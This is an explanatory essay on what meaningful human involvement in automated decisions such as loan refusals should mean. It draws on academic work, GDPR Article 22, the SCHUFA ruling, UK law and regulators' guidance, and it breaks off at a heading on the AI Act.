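# Human Involvement in Algorithmic Decisions: What It Should Mean and When It Should Happen

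## What is an algorithmic decision, and where can a person take part in it?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that is based wholly or partly on a computer system's calculations about them. Lenders use such systems to estimate whether a borrower will repay, courts to estimate whether an offender will offend again, employers to rank applicants, and hospitals to sort patients by urgency. The algorithmic output is what the system produces about a case, such as a score, ranking, prediction or recommendation. In some organisations, the output determines the decision and nobody looks at it. In others, a person takes part in the decision. Many laws and ethics codes require a person to take part, but often do not specify what that person should do or when.

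A machine can act automatically without making a decision of its own. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a business that has chosen which payment cards to take. When its system rejects a card, the system is applying a choice a person already made. A lettings platform that weighs someone's payment record and past landlords' ratings before allowing a lease is different, because the outcome depends on an evaluation of that person. Lending decisions usually depend on this kind of evaluation too.

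### One loan, from form to appeal

Consumer credit has moved from one extreme of human involvement to the other. Fifty years ago, an American borrower typically applied in person at a bank, and a loan officer approved and priced the loan at his or her discretion (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025). The same paper audits the records of an online platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human intervention.

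Suppose a hospital porter applies online for a three-year loan of €8,000 to replace her car. Last year she took six months' unpaid leave to look after her father, and she has been back at work full time since. The lender first collects data on her income, outgoings, debts and credit record. (The Council of the EU's text of the 2023 consumer credit directive bars lenders from using social networks as a source and from relying on credit history alone.) Her file shows a six-month gap in her income but not the reason for it. That reason is contextual information, a relevant fact that the algorithm does not have but a person could find out.

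A model trained on earlier borrowers then turns the file into a score, say a 22% chance that she will default. If the model is calibrated, about 22 in every 100 applicants given this score will default. Calibration is a property of the whole set of applicants, so it can't show whether the porter will default. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions under UK law, that a model can also be calibrated for a population but not for a group within it.

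Coots and colleagues found what looks like a real case of this. On about 79,000 loans from 2019, the platform earned 9.1% a year from women and 8.3% from men, which suggests that it charged women for risk they did not carry. The platform withheld its own score, so the researchers tested a model they had trained on the same data, without race or gender. This model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. If the porter's lender has a similar model, her 22% is too high, and nobody could tell from the number alone.

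The score becomes a decision when someone, or some rule, turns 22% into a yes or a no. This lender refuses everyone above 15%. The refusal takes effect when the lender acts on it and the porter goes without her car. That may be seconds or days after the decision, and a person can stop a mistake before it reaches her only in that interval. Afterwards she can appeal. Where the lender used automated processing, the EU directive gives her the right to get an explanation, put her side, and ask for a review. Those rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Spain had not approved its reform by that date, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

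Nobody can check the score against the outcome at any of these steps, because the porter has neither repaid nor defaulted yet. If the lender refuses her, nobody will ever find out which she would have done.

### Four arrangements

A loan officer could decide without seeing the score. The officer reads the file, notices the gap, phones, and hears about the father. This is an independent human decision, and it gives the porter a good chance that someone will understand her leave before the decision affects her. But the outcome also depends on which officer picks up the file. Sargeant and colleagues include longer waits and differences between loan officers among the disadvantages of manual review.

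If the same file has the model's prediction, "22%", at the top, the officer makes an assisted human decision. Sargeant and colleagues write the unaided decision as *r*(*x*) and the aided one as *r*(*x*; *f*(*x*)), where *x* is the applicant's file and *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction. The officer and the file are the same in both, so any difference comes from the prediction, which can make the decision better or worse. With the score, the officer might notice a pattern of late payments that a quick reading would miss, but might also decide that there is no point in telephoning.

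Automation bias means giving an algorithmic output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and automation neglect means giving it less. Neither is easy to spot from outside. An officer who follows a good score 99 times in 100 may be right to do so, while one who follows a bad score half the time may be far too trusting. Showing bias therefore requires evidence about the score as well as the officer. The porter has no such evidence. Her letter has an officer's name on it, but she cannot tell whether that officer weighed the score or copied it.

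In another arrangement, the system issues the refusal and a person can override it. Refusals wait in a queue until six in the evening, and any that an officer hasn't pulled out by then are sent. If the officer is off sick or has four hundred cases in the queue, the porter's refusal is sent with the others. Her prospects depend on whether someone notices her case, and a score of 22% against a limit of 15% doesn't stand out.

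In the remaining arrangement, the system refuses the porter within seconds, and a person looks at her case only if she objects. The ICO describes a bank that sets credit limits this way. Applicants who pass get their money at once and never need a person. But the porter has to learn that she may object, work out what went wrong, and write in. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the lender then has a month to act, and up to two more if the request is complex. She can, however, explain the leave in her own words, perhaps to the first person who has looked at her case.

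Two things vary across these arrangements: whether the person uses the algorithmic output, and when the person comes in.

| Arrangement | Does the officer use the score? | When does the officer come in? | What if no officer acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides without the score | No | Before the decision | No decision; the porter waits |
| Officer weighs the score | Yes | Before the decision | No decision; the porter waits |
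| Machine decides unless an officer overrides it | Usually | After the decision, before it takes effect | The refusal takes effect |
| Machine decides and an officer hears appeals | The lender can choose | After the refusal takes effect, if she asks | The refusal stands |

A lender could also hide the score from whoever hears appeals, so that the porter gets a fresh judgment on appeal instead of at the first decision. Within a single case, an officer can judge first without the score and then with it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants playing loan officers read a borrower's details and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to approve the loan. They then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their answer. This workflow is human-first, whereas an AI-first workflow would have shown them the prediction from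 the start.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

A lender could advertise a "human in the loop" under any of the four arrangements, including appeals. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to 1978 work on remotely operated undersea equipment. There, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machinery, and engineers could insert a human into that loop. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems have no such return path. This is a little too strong for lending, since lenders can use repayment records to train the next model, but that loop takes years and does not include the officer who has the porter's file.

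They argue more convincingly that people use "in the loop" in two senses. A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information and normally expects you to do nothing. In a control loop, information leads to an instruction that changes what happens. A lender that emails an officer a daily list of refusals has a human in the loop only in the informational sense.

The term also has specialist meanings, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, it means a user who must prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, it means a person who authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, it means someone whose responses help to train the model, and who may never see a live case.

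Wilson and colleagues say "on the loop" usually describes someone who can intervene but does not have to. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) instead ties the terms to risk, with humans in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and on the loop for low-risk ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a third position, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

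Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that describes a system as favorably as possible and leaves out its drawbacks. When a system is said to have a "human in the loop", they suggest asking whether the person takes part in training the system or in making decisions, what effect the person has on those decisions, and whether there is evidence of that effect. They make an argument about language and do not measure how often vendors mislead people this way.

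### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the two phrases and defines them causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, which makes the contribution constitutive. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them, which makes the role corrective. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

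The difference is easy to miss because the two can look alike in the office. Baum and Laux illustrate it with two steps on a well-known ten-step scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more increase in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a change in the kind of role the person has. If the same officer, with the same screen and files, does nothing for a day, no refusals are issued under an approval requirement, while a full day's worth are issued under a time-limited veto.

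A gate does not necessarily protect the porter better than a switch. An officer who must click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without reading, is still a gate on this definition. Baum and Laux deny that such an officer oversees anything, and think that someone with a well-designed switch and real preparation may do more good. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts their taxonomy, agrees that routine approval provides no oversight. If the officer's click has no real influence on the outcome, the refusal is in substance a solely automated decision.

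Corrections can come at three times. Live correction, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, changes an individual decision before it takes effect, as when an officer pulls the porter's refusal out of the queue. A refusal that the lender holds overnight for a batch check still counts as live, because someone can step in before it takes effect. Periodic (asynchronous) correction changes how future cases are decided. The lender's risk team might go through last month's refusals, notice that the model treats all gaps in income alike, and retrain it. That would help next year's carers but not the porter. Correction in advance (anticipatory) sets limits before the system runs, such as a rule that it may not refuse anyone over a gap of less than a year. Such a rule counts as human correction, rather than ordinary design, only if the lender can revise it in light of the results.

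None of these labels neatly fits an individual appeal. An appeal comes too late to be live, but it reopens one person's case, which periodic review as Baum and Laux describe it does not do. They note that the labels depend on where one draws the boundaries of a process, so the appeal can be classified by treating it as separate from the refusal. The reviewer then has no part in the refusal and is a gate in the appeal.

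Baum and Laux separate the question of whether the officer's judgment is really the officer's own from the causal question. They distinguish complementary intelligence, where the person could in principle have reached the same judgment independently, from hybrid intelligence, where the judgment could not have had the same content without the machine. Their clearest example of hybrid intelligence is a surgeon who sees the edges of a tissue through an augmented-reality overlay.

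A person can see an algorithm's output and still exercise complementary judgment. In Baum and Laux's example, a judge has a reoffending score and weighs it alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. This is how an assisted decision ought to go, but whether judges manage it is an empirical question. Baum and Laux cite work by Green and Chen showing that risk scores can alter people's decisions and sometimes make them worse.

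The machine can also keep influencing people's decisions when they no longer see its output. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that they have absorbed its way of identifying danger, and use it even when overriding the system. A loan officer who has worked with scores for ten years might look at the porter's six-month gap and think "about 20%" with no score on the screen. Hiding the score makes the officer's decision independent of that score, but the officer may still have learned from the same model what a risky borrower looks like.

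## What is a human decision-maker meant to add?

The porter's lender might want an officer in her case for several reasons, and each would give the officer a different job. An officer who is there to catch the model's mistakes needs time and a second source of evidence, while one who is there to take responsibility needs the power to approve the loan. Lawmakers who require a person rarely explain which job they have in mind. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles. A person may correct the system's results, take over when it breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or answer for the outcome. A person may also slow the system down, preserve a human job, help users deal with the system, or simply show that something has been done about automation. Crootof, Kaminski and Price suspect that many people in the loop now serve this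 last purpose.

They also warn that one reason for involving a human can be presented as another. Doctors who fear losing their jobs, for example, can say that patients need them to catch errors. A hospital can test that claim, and a better model might catch the errors instead, but no model would satisfy a wish to keep doctors employed.

### Catching errors

Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS handle fraud cases by itself. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't answer. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, Crootof and colleagues report, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. Even 44% is far too high an error rate for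 accusing people of fraud.

Reviewers can catch only the mistakes they don't make themselves. Suppose a lender's model gets 10 in 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and an officer working alone gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 2 cases, so the officer will disagree with the model in about 8 of the 10 cases where it is wrong. If the officer makes all the same mistakes as the model, the officer will catch none of them. To catch errors, the officer should therefore decide independently, and preferably use different evidence too, since an officer who reads the same thin file may misread it the same way.

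But the officer whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's will also disagree with it in 18 cases where the model is right. If the officer always has the last word, the lender ends up with 20 errors instead of 10. The 26 disagreements are useful only if somebody reviews those files more closely. Appeals catch fewer errors, because nobody appeals against a loan granted by mistake.

Bias is harder to catch than an individual error when a person reviews one case at a time. An officer can compare two photographs and reject a bad facial-recognition match, but a loan officer reading a single file could not have detected the overestimate of women's risk that Coots and colleagues found. Correcting such bias calls for periodic review of many cases together.

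### Missing facts and individual consideration

A model can also mislead when it handles its data correctly but lacks a relevant fact. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a system that estimates the risk of a treatment assumes that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. To adjust it, the doctor has to see the estimate and know what it assumes, so supplying the missing fact calls for an assisted decision.

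Sometimes only the person affected knows the relevant fact. The porter's officer could telephone her before refusing, or she could explain on appeal, if she can manage without a car for that long. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance because the system had flagged her in error. The mistake came out only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq finds the story troubling but doesn't think it justifies a general right to a human decision. If a system lacks information it needs, he argues, the agency should improve the data, because fixing one case leaves the fault in place for everyone else. That argument is persuasive for gaps in income, since a lender could ask about the reason for any leave, but less so for facts that nobody foresaw.

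Huq also objects that some rules allow no exceptions. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour applies even to a driver with a good excuse. Likewise, an officer who must refuse everyone above 15% cannot change the decision, whatever they learn about the porter's father. Someone who is there to supply missing facts needs permission to act on them.

The demand for individual consideration goes further, requiring officials to judge people on their own conduct and circumstances, regardless of what similar people have done. Huq explains its appeal with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend walks past and sees blue. If both are wrong, only the friend's mistake needs explaining, because her belief was supposed to depend on the actual screen. Huq thinks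 this difference matters for blame and deterrence. A court that punishes a theft needs evidence that depends on whether this defendant stole. A lender is only forecasting, so on his account it may rely on what other borrowers did. He adds that machines can use individual evidence too, and that people generalise all the time.

This seems right about the 22%, but the refusal involves more than a forecast. Whether leave to care for a parent should count against someone is partly a moral question, and Huq himself says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. Crootof and colleagues write that people can widen or narrow what counts in a case, using a shared sense of what it would be unfair to ignore. An officer can do this while looking at the score, if the lender allows enough time and discretion.

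### Dignity

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, and a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. They cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who feared that people's "data shadows" would come to carry more authority than the people themselves. In the weaker version, which they find more palatable, the human decision-maker protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the affected person's circumstances or letting them object.

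The weaker version is compatible with an assisted decision or an appeal, but the strong version requires an independent decision. If the wrong lies in reducing the porter to her data, an officer who starts from "22%" has already partly committed it. Mireille Hildebrandt, another scholar whom they discuss, argues that no single computation captures a person, because anyone's behaviour can be computed in several ways. She would give people a right to reject a computation or to have a different one. A lender could provide a different computation by using another model, without involving an officer.

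Huq doubts that people always protect dignity better than machines do. An official with a long queue may rank an applicant in minutes, air her failings in front of others, or take a dislike to her. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, have found it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same about an automated service. He offers these examples only as suggestive. They also give some reason to offer people a choice, since some may feel humiliated by an official and others by a machine.

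### Reasons, and someone to hold responsible

A duty to give reasons informs the person affected by a decision and restrains the person who makes it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes reputation, colleagues' approval and the prospect of an unpleasant review as pressures on a human decision-maker. A model has no reputation to lose, so generating an explanation from it does not restrain it in the same way.

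Crootof and colleagues write that a person whose role is to justify decisions needs insight into the machine's decision but no power to change it. That may be enough to explain a refusal, but it gives up the restraint, since an officer who can't change the result has no reason to take care over it. The porter would get an honest account of someone's reasoning only from a person who had decided her case, with or without the score, or who decided it afresh on appeal. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that the reasons for a machine's decision lie in its designers' choices. Those choices might explain the 15% limit, but they would not explain what in the porter's file produced the 22%.

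Crootof and colleagues say that a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what happens when those conditions are missing. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Crootof and colleagues add that this also shields the people who designed, bought or installed the system.

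Their account of the destroyer USS *John McCain* shows how this can happen. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

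A loan officer with four hundred refusals in the queue is in a milder version of the same position. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) says that arrangements with a person in the loop often fail for reasons beyond that person's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility without making scapegoats. Reviewers need competence as well as power. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that organisations should assess their reviewers too, because adding a person doesn't by itself protect anyone. An officer who can stop a refusal before it takes effect, and has time to consider it, is therefore responsible for it, while whoever set the 15% limit is responsible for that limit.

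### Three rights under one name

Governments have combined many of these aims into a single promise. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds endorsements of this right from the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay, among others. Together the endorsing bodies govern most of the world's population. The paper distinguishes three forms of the right.

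The first is a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer. The porter would use it after being refused, and it would suit someone whose case depends on a missing fact.

Another form lets people opt out of AI decision-making and have a person decide instead. This suits anyone who objects to machine judgment as such. But if the porter has to choose when she applies, she won't know whether the machine would have approved her.

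The third form excludes machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. According to Crootof and colleagues, France bans automated decision-making in its courts. Exclusion protects people who would never think to ask for a human decision-maker, and it is the only form that fully satisfies the strong argument from dignity. It also denies machine decisions to people who would have done better with them.

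All three depend on telling a human decision from an AI one, and the paper warns that this is not always possible and that hybrid decision-makers will make it harder. If the porter opts out and her officer then works from a model's summary of her file, it is unclear whether she got what she asked for. Huq finds the same difficulty with machine decisions, since people choose a model's design and training data and no decision is therefore free of human judgment. He concludes that the right makes sense only as a claim about timing, meaning that a person must exercise judgment after the machine has classified the individual.

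### A better machine instead

Huq would replace this right with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", by which he means more than statistical calibration. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail for later work.

Huq's argument covers only state decisions that suit machines, which are predictions made in large numbers, with plenty of past data and a measurable outcome. That excludes most trials, and also rating teachers if no good measure of a teacher's contribution exists. For the rest, he argues that machines generally make fewer errors than people, and that adding a reviewer has drawbacks that are easy to miss in stories like Taylor's. The reviewer will reverse some correct results as well as wrong ones.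 Huq cites evidence that overrides usually increase errors, and he doubts that the people who appeal are those with the best cases. A mistaken reversal may release a defendant who then commits a violent crime, or give one claimant a benefit that another needed. He would therefore judge a system by its whole mix of errors and spend the money on audits instead of reviewers. He points out that criminal law already accepts some wrongful convictions, because it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty.

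Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it similarly puzzling that lawmakers insist more on human involvement as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) defends this instinct on grounds of dignity, arguing that humans should have the final say, or at least review decisions, in matters such as credit, health care, employment and criminal justice.

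Defenders of that instinct can concede the point about accuracy. Crootof and colleagues, who take no collective position on whether people or machines should decide, suggest that judges might deserve a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, because a judge adds dignity and justification. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan argues that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on treating them as responsible equals who take part in decisions about them. Huq writes in a footnote that he doesn't find this argument compelling, but admits he may have no complete answer to it. He and Allan disagree about whether a hearing has value when it would not change the result, and comparing error rates can't resolve that disagreement. Allan's argument applies less to a private lender, because a lender doesn't ask for the porter's allegiance.

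A right to contest would also have a practical advantage over the right Huq proposes, since it would at least let the porter explain the six months. Huq wants courts to enforce his right, but if an audit found the lender's model sound, the porter would have no claim under that right, even if she would in fact have repaid. He accepts this because he thinks an error alone does not show that the system wronged anyone.

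Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is as critical of the right as Huq but proposes a different remedy. He tests the European right against the purposes its supporters give for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He argues that the law should protect human agency rather than human decisions, through involvement before, after and above the loop. For the porter's lender, involvement beforehand could mean people deciding whether the model may count caring leave at all, which would help every later applicant with a gap like hers. The porter could speak for herself only through involvement afterwards, when the refusal has already taken effect.

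## What do data protection and AI laws count as human involvement?

The European right that Adams-Prassl criticises comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

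Regulators read this right as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so neither its ban nor its safeguards apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Companies therefore have a reason to involve someone, even if only nominally. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this and wrote in joint guidelines, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines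 ask for someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

Even genuine human involvement can leave the porter with fewer rights. If an officer spends five minutes on her file and this counts as meaningful, the GDPR no longer entitles her to have a second person review the decision. The consumer credit directive partly fills that gap, because its right to a review applies even if an officer took part.

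Article 22 does not specify whether the person may see the algorithmic output or when they should become involved. A recent case addresses the second question only for decisions made without any human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority found no human intervention at all, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator,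 so it did not have to decide how much would have been enough. Uber has appealed and denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to a report carried by Euronext.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Member states dropped these changes in their first draft compromise (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026) and agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU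 member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports changes on AI training, cookies and security incidents, and mentions none to Article 22. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, so the 2018 wording stands for now.

### When the score is already the decision

A company that supplies a score can fall under Article 22 even if it leaves the final decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had calculated a woman's probability of repaying, and a bank had refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

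The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

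Suppose the porter's 22% comes from an agency like SCHUFA, and an officer at her lender signs the refusal. If the lender refuses almost everyone with such a score, the agency has already made an automated decision about her, and the officer's signature does not change that. Human involvement that begins after the score is produced can therefore come too late, even if it comes before the refusal.

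The ruling gives no percentage for "strongly", and the test measures reliance regardless of accuracy. A lender's refusal rate doesn't show whether its officers read the files or copied the scores, so a court would need to know what they did with each file.

The ICO divides the process differently. Its draft guidance treats an insurer's risk score as profiling, meaning an automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. Under the guidance, the automated decision occurs when the insurer sets a premium from that score without meaningful human involvement. Staff involvement in setting the premium therefore matters more than it would under SCHUFA. The European ruling came after the UK had left the EU and does not bind British courts.

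### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender can now automatically refuse someone like the porter without first showing contractual necessity, consent or legal authority.

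Two restrictions remain. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. Organisations also may not base an automated decision on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes that the law approves in advance.

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The phrase "in the taking of" excludes a person who becomes involved only on appeal. It does not settle whether a person involved before the decision is made should see the system's output.

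If a decision is significant and solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to provide four safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular cases have meaningful human involvement and set out how and when organisations must provide the safeguards. A minister could therefore decide that a quick look at a summary screen is enough, or that it never is, without amending the definition.

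Other parts of the Act use different tests. Police forces can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and a person is meaningfully involved in the reconsideration. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Their decisions apparently fall outside this category even if nobody uses the opportunity, whereas other organisations need somebody to use it.

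### Five criteria and a deadline

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says, a person should:

1. review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
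5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the person should apply it to every decision they make about someone. Spot checks therefore do not count as involvement, because nobody is involved in the unchecked cases. Designing the system doesn't count, since the designers finish long before any particular applicant appears. Entering the data doesn't count either. The organisation should also keep a record of what the person did.

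The guidance is firmest about timing. A person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. The lender can therefore involve someone at any point after the porter applies and before it refuses her.

The override queue would usually fail, because no person is involved in a refusal that goes out unread, even though someone had the power to stop it. If the officer did open all four hundred in an eight-hour day, they would have 72 seconds for each. The ICO sets no minimum time, and whether 72 seconds is enough to take the relevant data into account presumably depends on the file.

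One of the ICO's examples makes meaningful involvement look easier than it is. An employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning. The manager is checking past events and can ask the worker about them. A loan officer who is told that an applicant has a 22% chance of default has only a prediction. The ICO recognises that profiling is often hard for reviewers to explain or challenge, but doesn't say how they should reach a view of their own.

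The guidance does not require reviewers to reach a judgment before seeing the output. Its criteria require the person to review a decision and consider the data behind it, which an officer can do with "22%" at the top of the page. The officer reads the number, then the file, finds nothing to contradict the number, and refuses. If the officer has the necessary training and authority, this satisfies the five criteria. A human-first workflow would also satisfy them, and the guidance does not recommend one approach over the other.

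The fifth criterion is also awkward in the porter's case, because the data used to refuse her doesn't include the reason for her leave. An officer could telephone to ask, but the criterion doesn't call for it.

### Involvement and intervention

The missing fact can be considered through human intervention, which the ICO distinguishes from human involvement. Involvement is a person's part in making the decision, and it determines whether the safeguards apply. Intervention is one of those safeguards, a review that people can request after a machine has made a significant decision about them.

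A person who intervenes needs much the same authority and training, but the ICO says this reviewer should have the original facts and must also consider any new evidence the applicant supplies. So someone is guaranteed to read the porter's explanation only after she has been refused, and only if she asks. Spot checks don't count either, because she has to be able to start the review herself. The reviewer may see the 22% score, and the ICO asks them to understand the system's outputs, so the porter has no right to a fresh judgment from someone who hasn't seen it. The ICO also tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

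All of this is provisional. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls both the guidance on automated decisions and a code of practice "forthcoming".

The distinction already affects how firms describe their systems. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the ICO, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that these systems keep some human involvement. That inference is generous, because the ICO also found, in a finding quoted by Chambers, that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. In finance, 55% of AI uses involved automated decisions, but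 only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The legal position of the other 98% depends on what the people involved actually did.

### The Dutch regulator on what people see first

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document covers many of the same points in more practical detail. In it, "human intervention" mostly means what the ICO calls involvement, a person's part in the process before the final decision. The document consists largely of questions for organisations to ask themselves, but the authority says it is not a checklist. It is a draft from March 2025, which the authority planned to revise.

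On timing, the authority distinguishes cases by how much the algorithm has decided before a person gets involved. One teacher might be asked to confirm an algorithm's label of a pupil as a "slacker". Another might receive several facts about the pupil from an algorithm and draw their own conclusion. Because the decision has essentially been made once the output is finished, the authority considers a check at that stage less meaningful, especially if nobody can tell how the algorithm produced the output. It accepts that a thorough analysis can still be meaningful then. The ICO's deadline would treat both teachers alike, provided that each could change the result.

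The document also covers the order in which people see information. The authority warns of anchoring, the tendency to stick with what one sees first, such as the label "potential fraudster". To test whether assessors have enough room to use their own judgment, it suggests having them make several decisions before the algorithm gives any input, then comparing the two sets. It also suggests regularly giving them a case to decide entirely without the algorithm. These measures are meant to test and maintain assessors' judgment. The authority does not propose that every applicant get an independent human decision.

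It is clearer than the ICO about missing facts. It says that assessors should be able to consider facts missing from the algorithm's data, and sometimes to contact the person concerned. For example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The porter's six months are a similar case. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to judge whether such facts matter. It adds that people may dislike requests for more information, and that an investigation can itself affect them significantly.

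Formal authority to overrule the algorithm may not be enough either. The document describes employment offices in Poland where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. The authority suggests that organisations start by counting how often staff disagree with the output. An organisation can also plant misleading outputs and see who notices, which tests more directly whether staff are reading them.

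### Oversight under the AI Act

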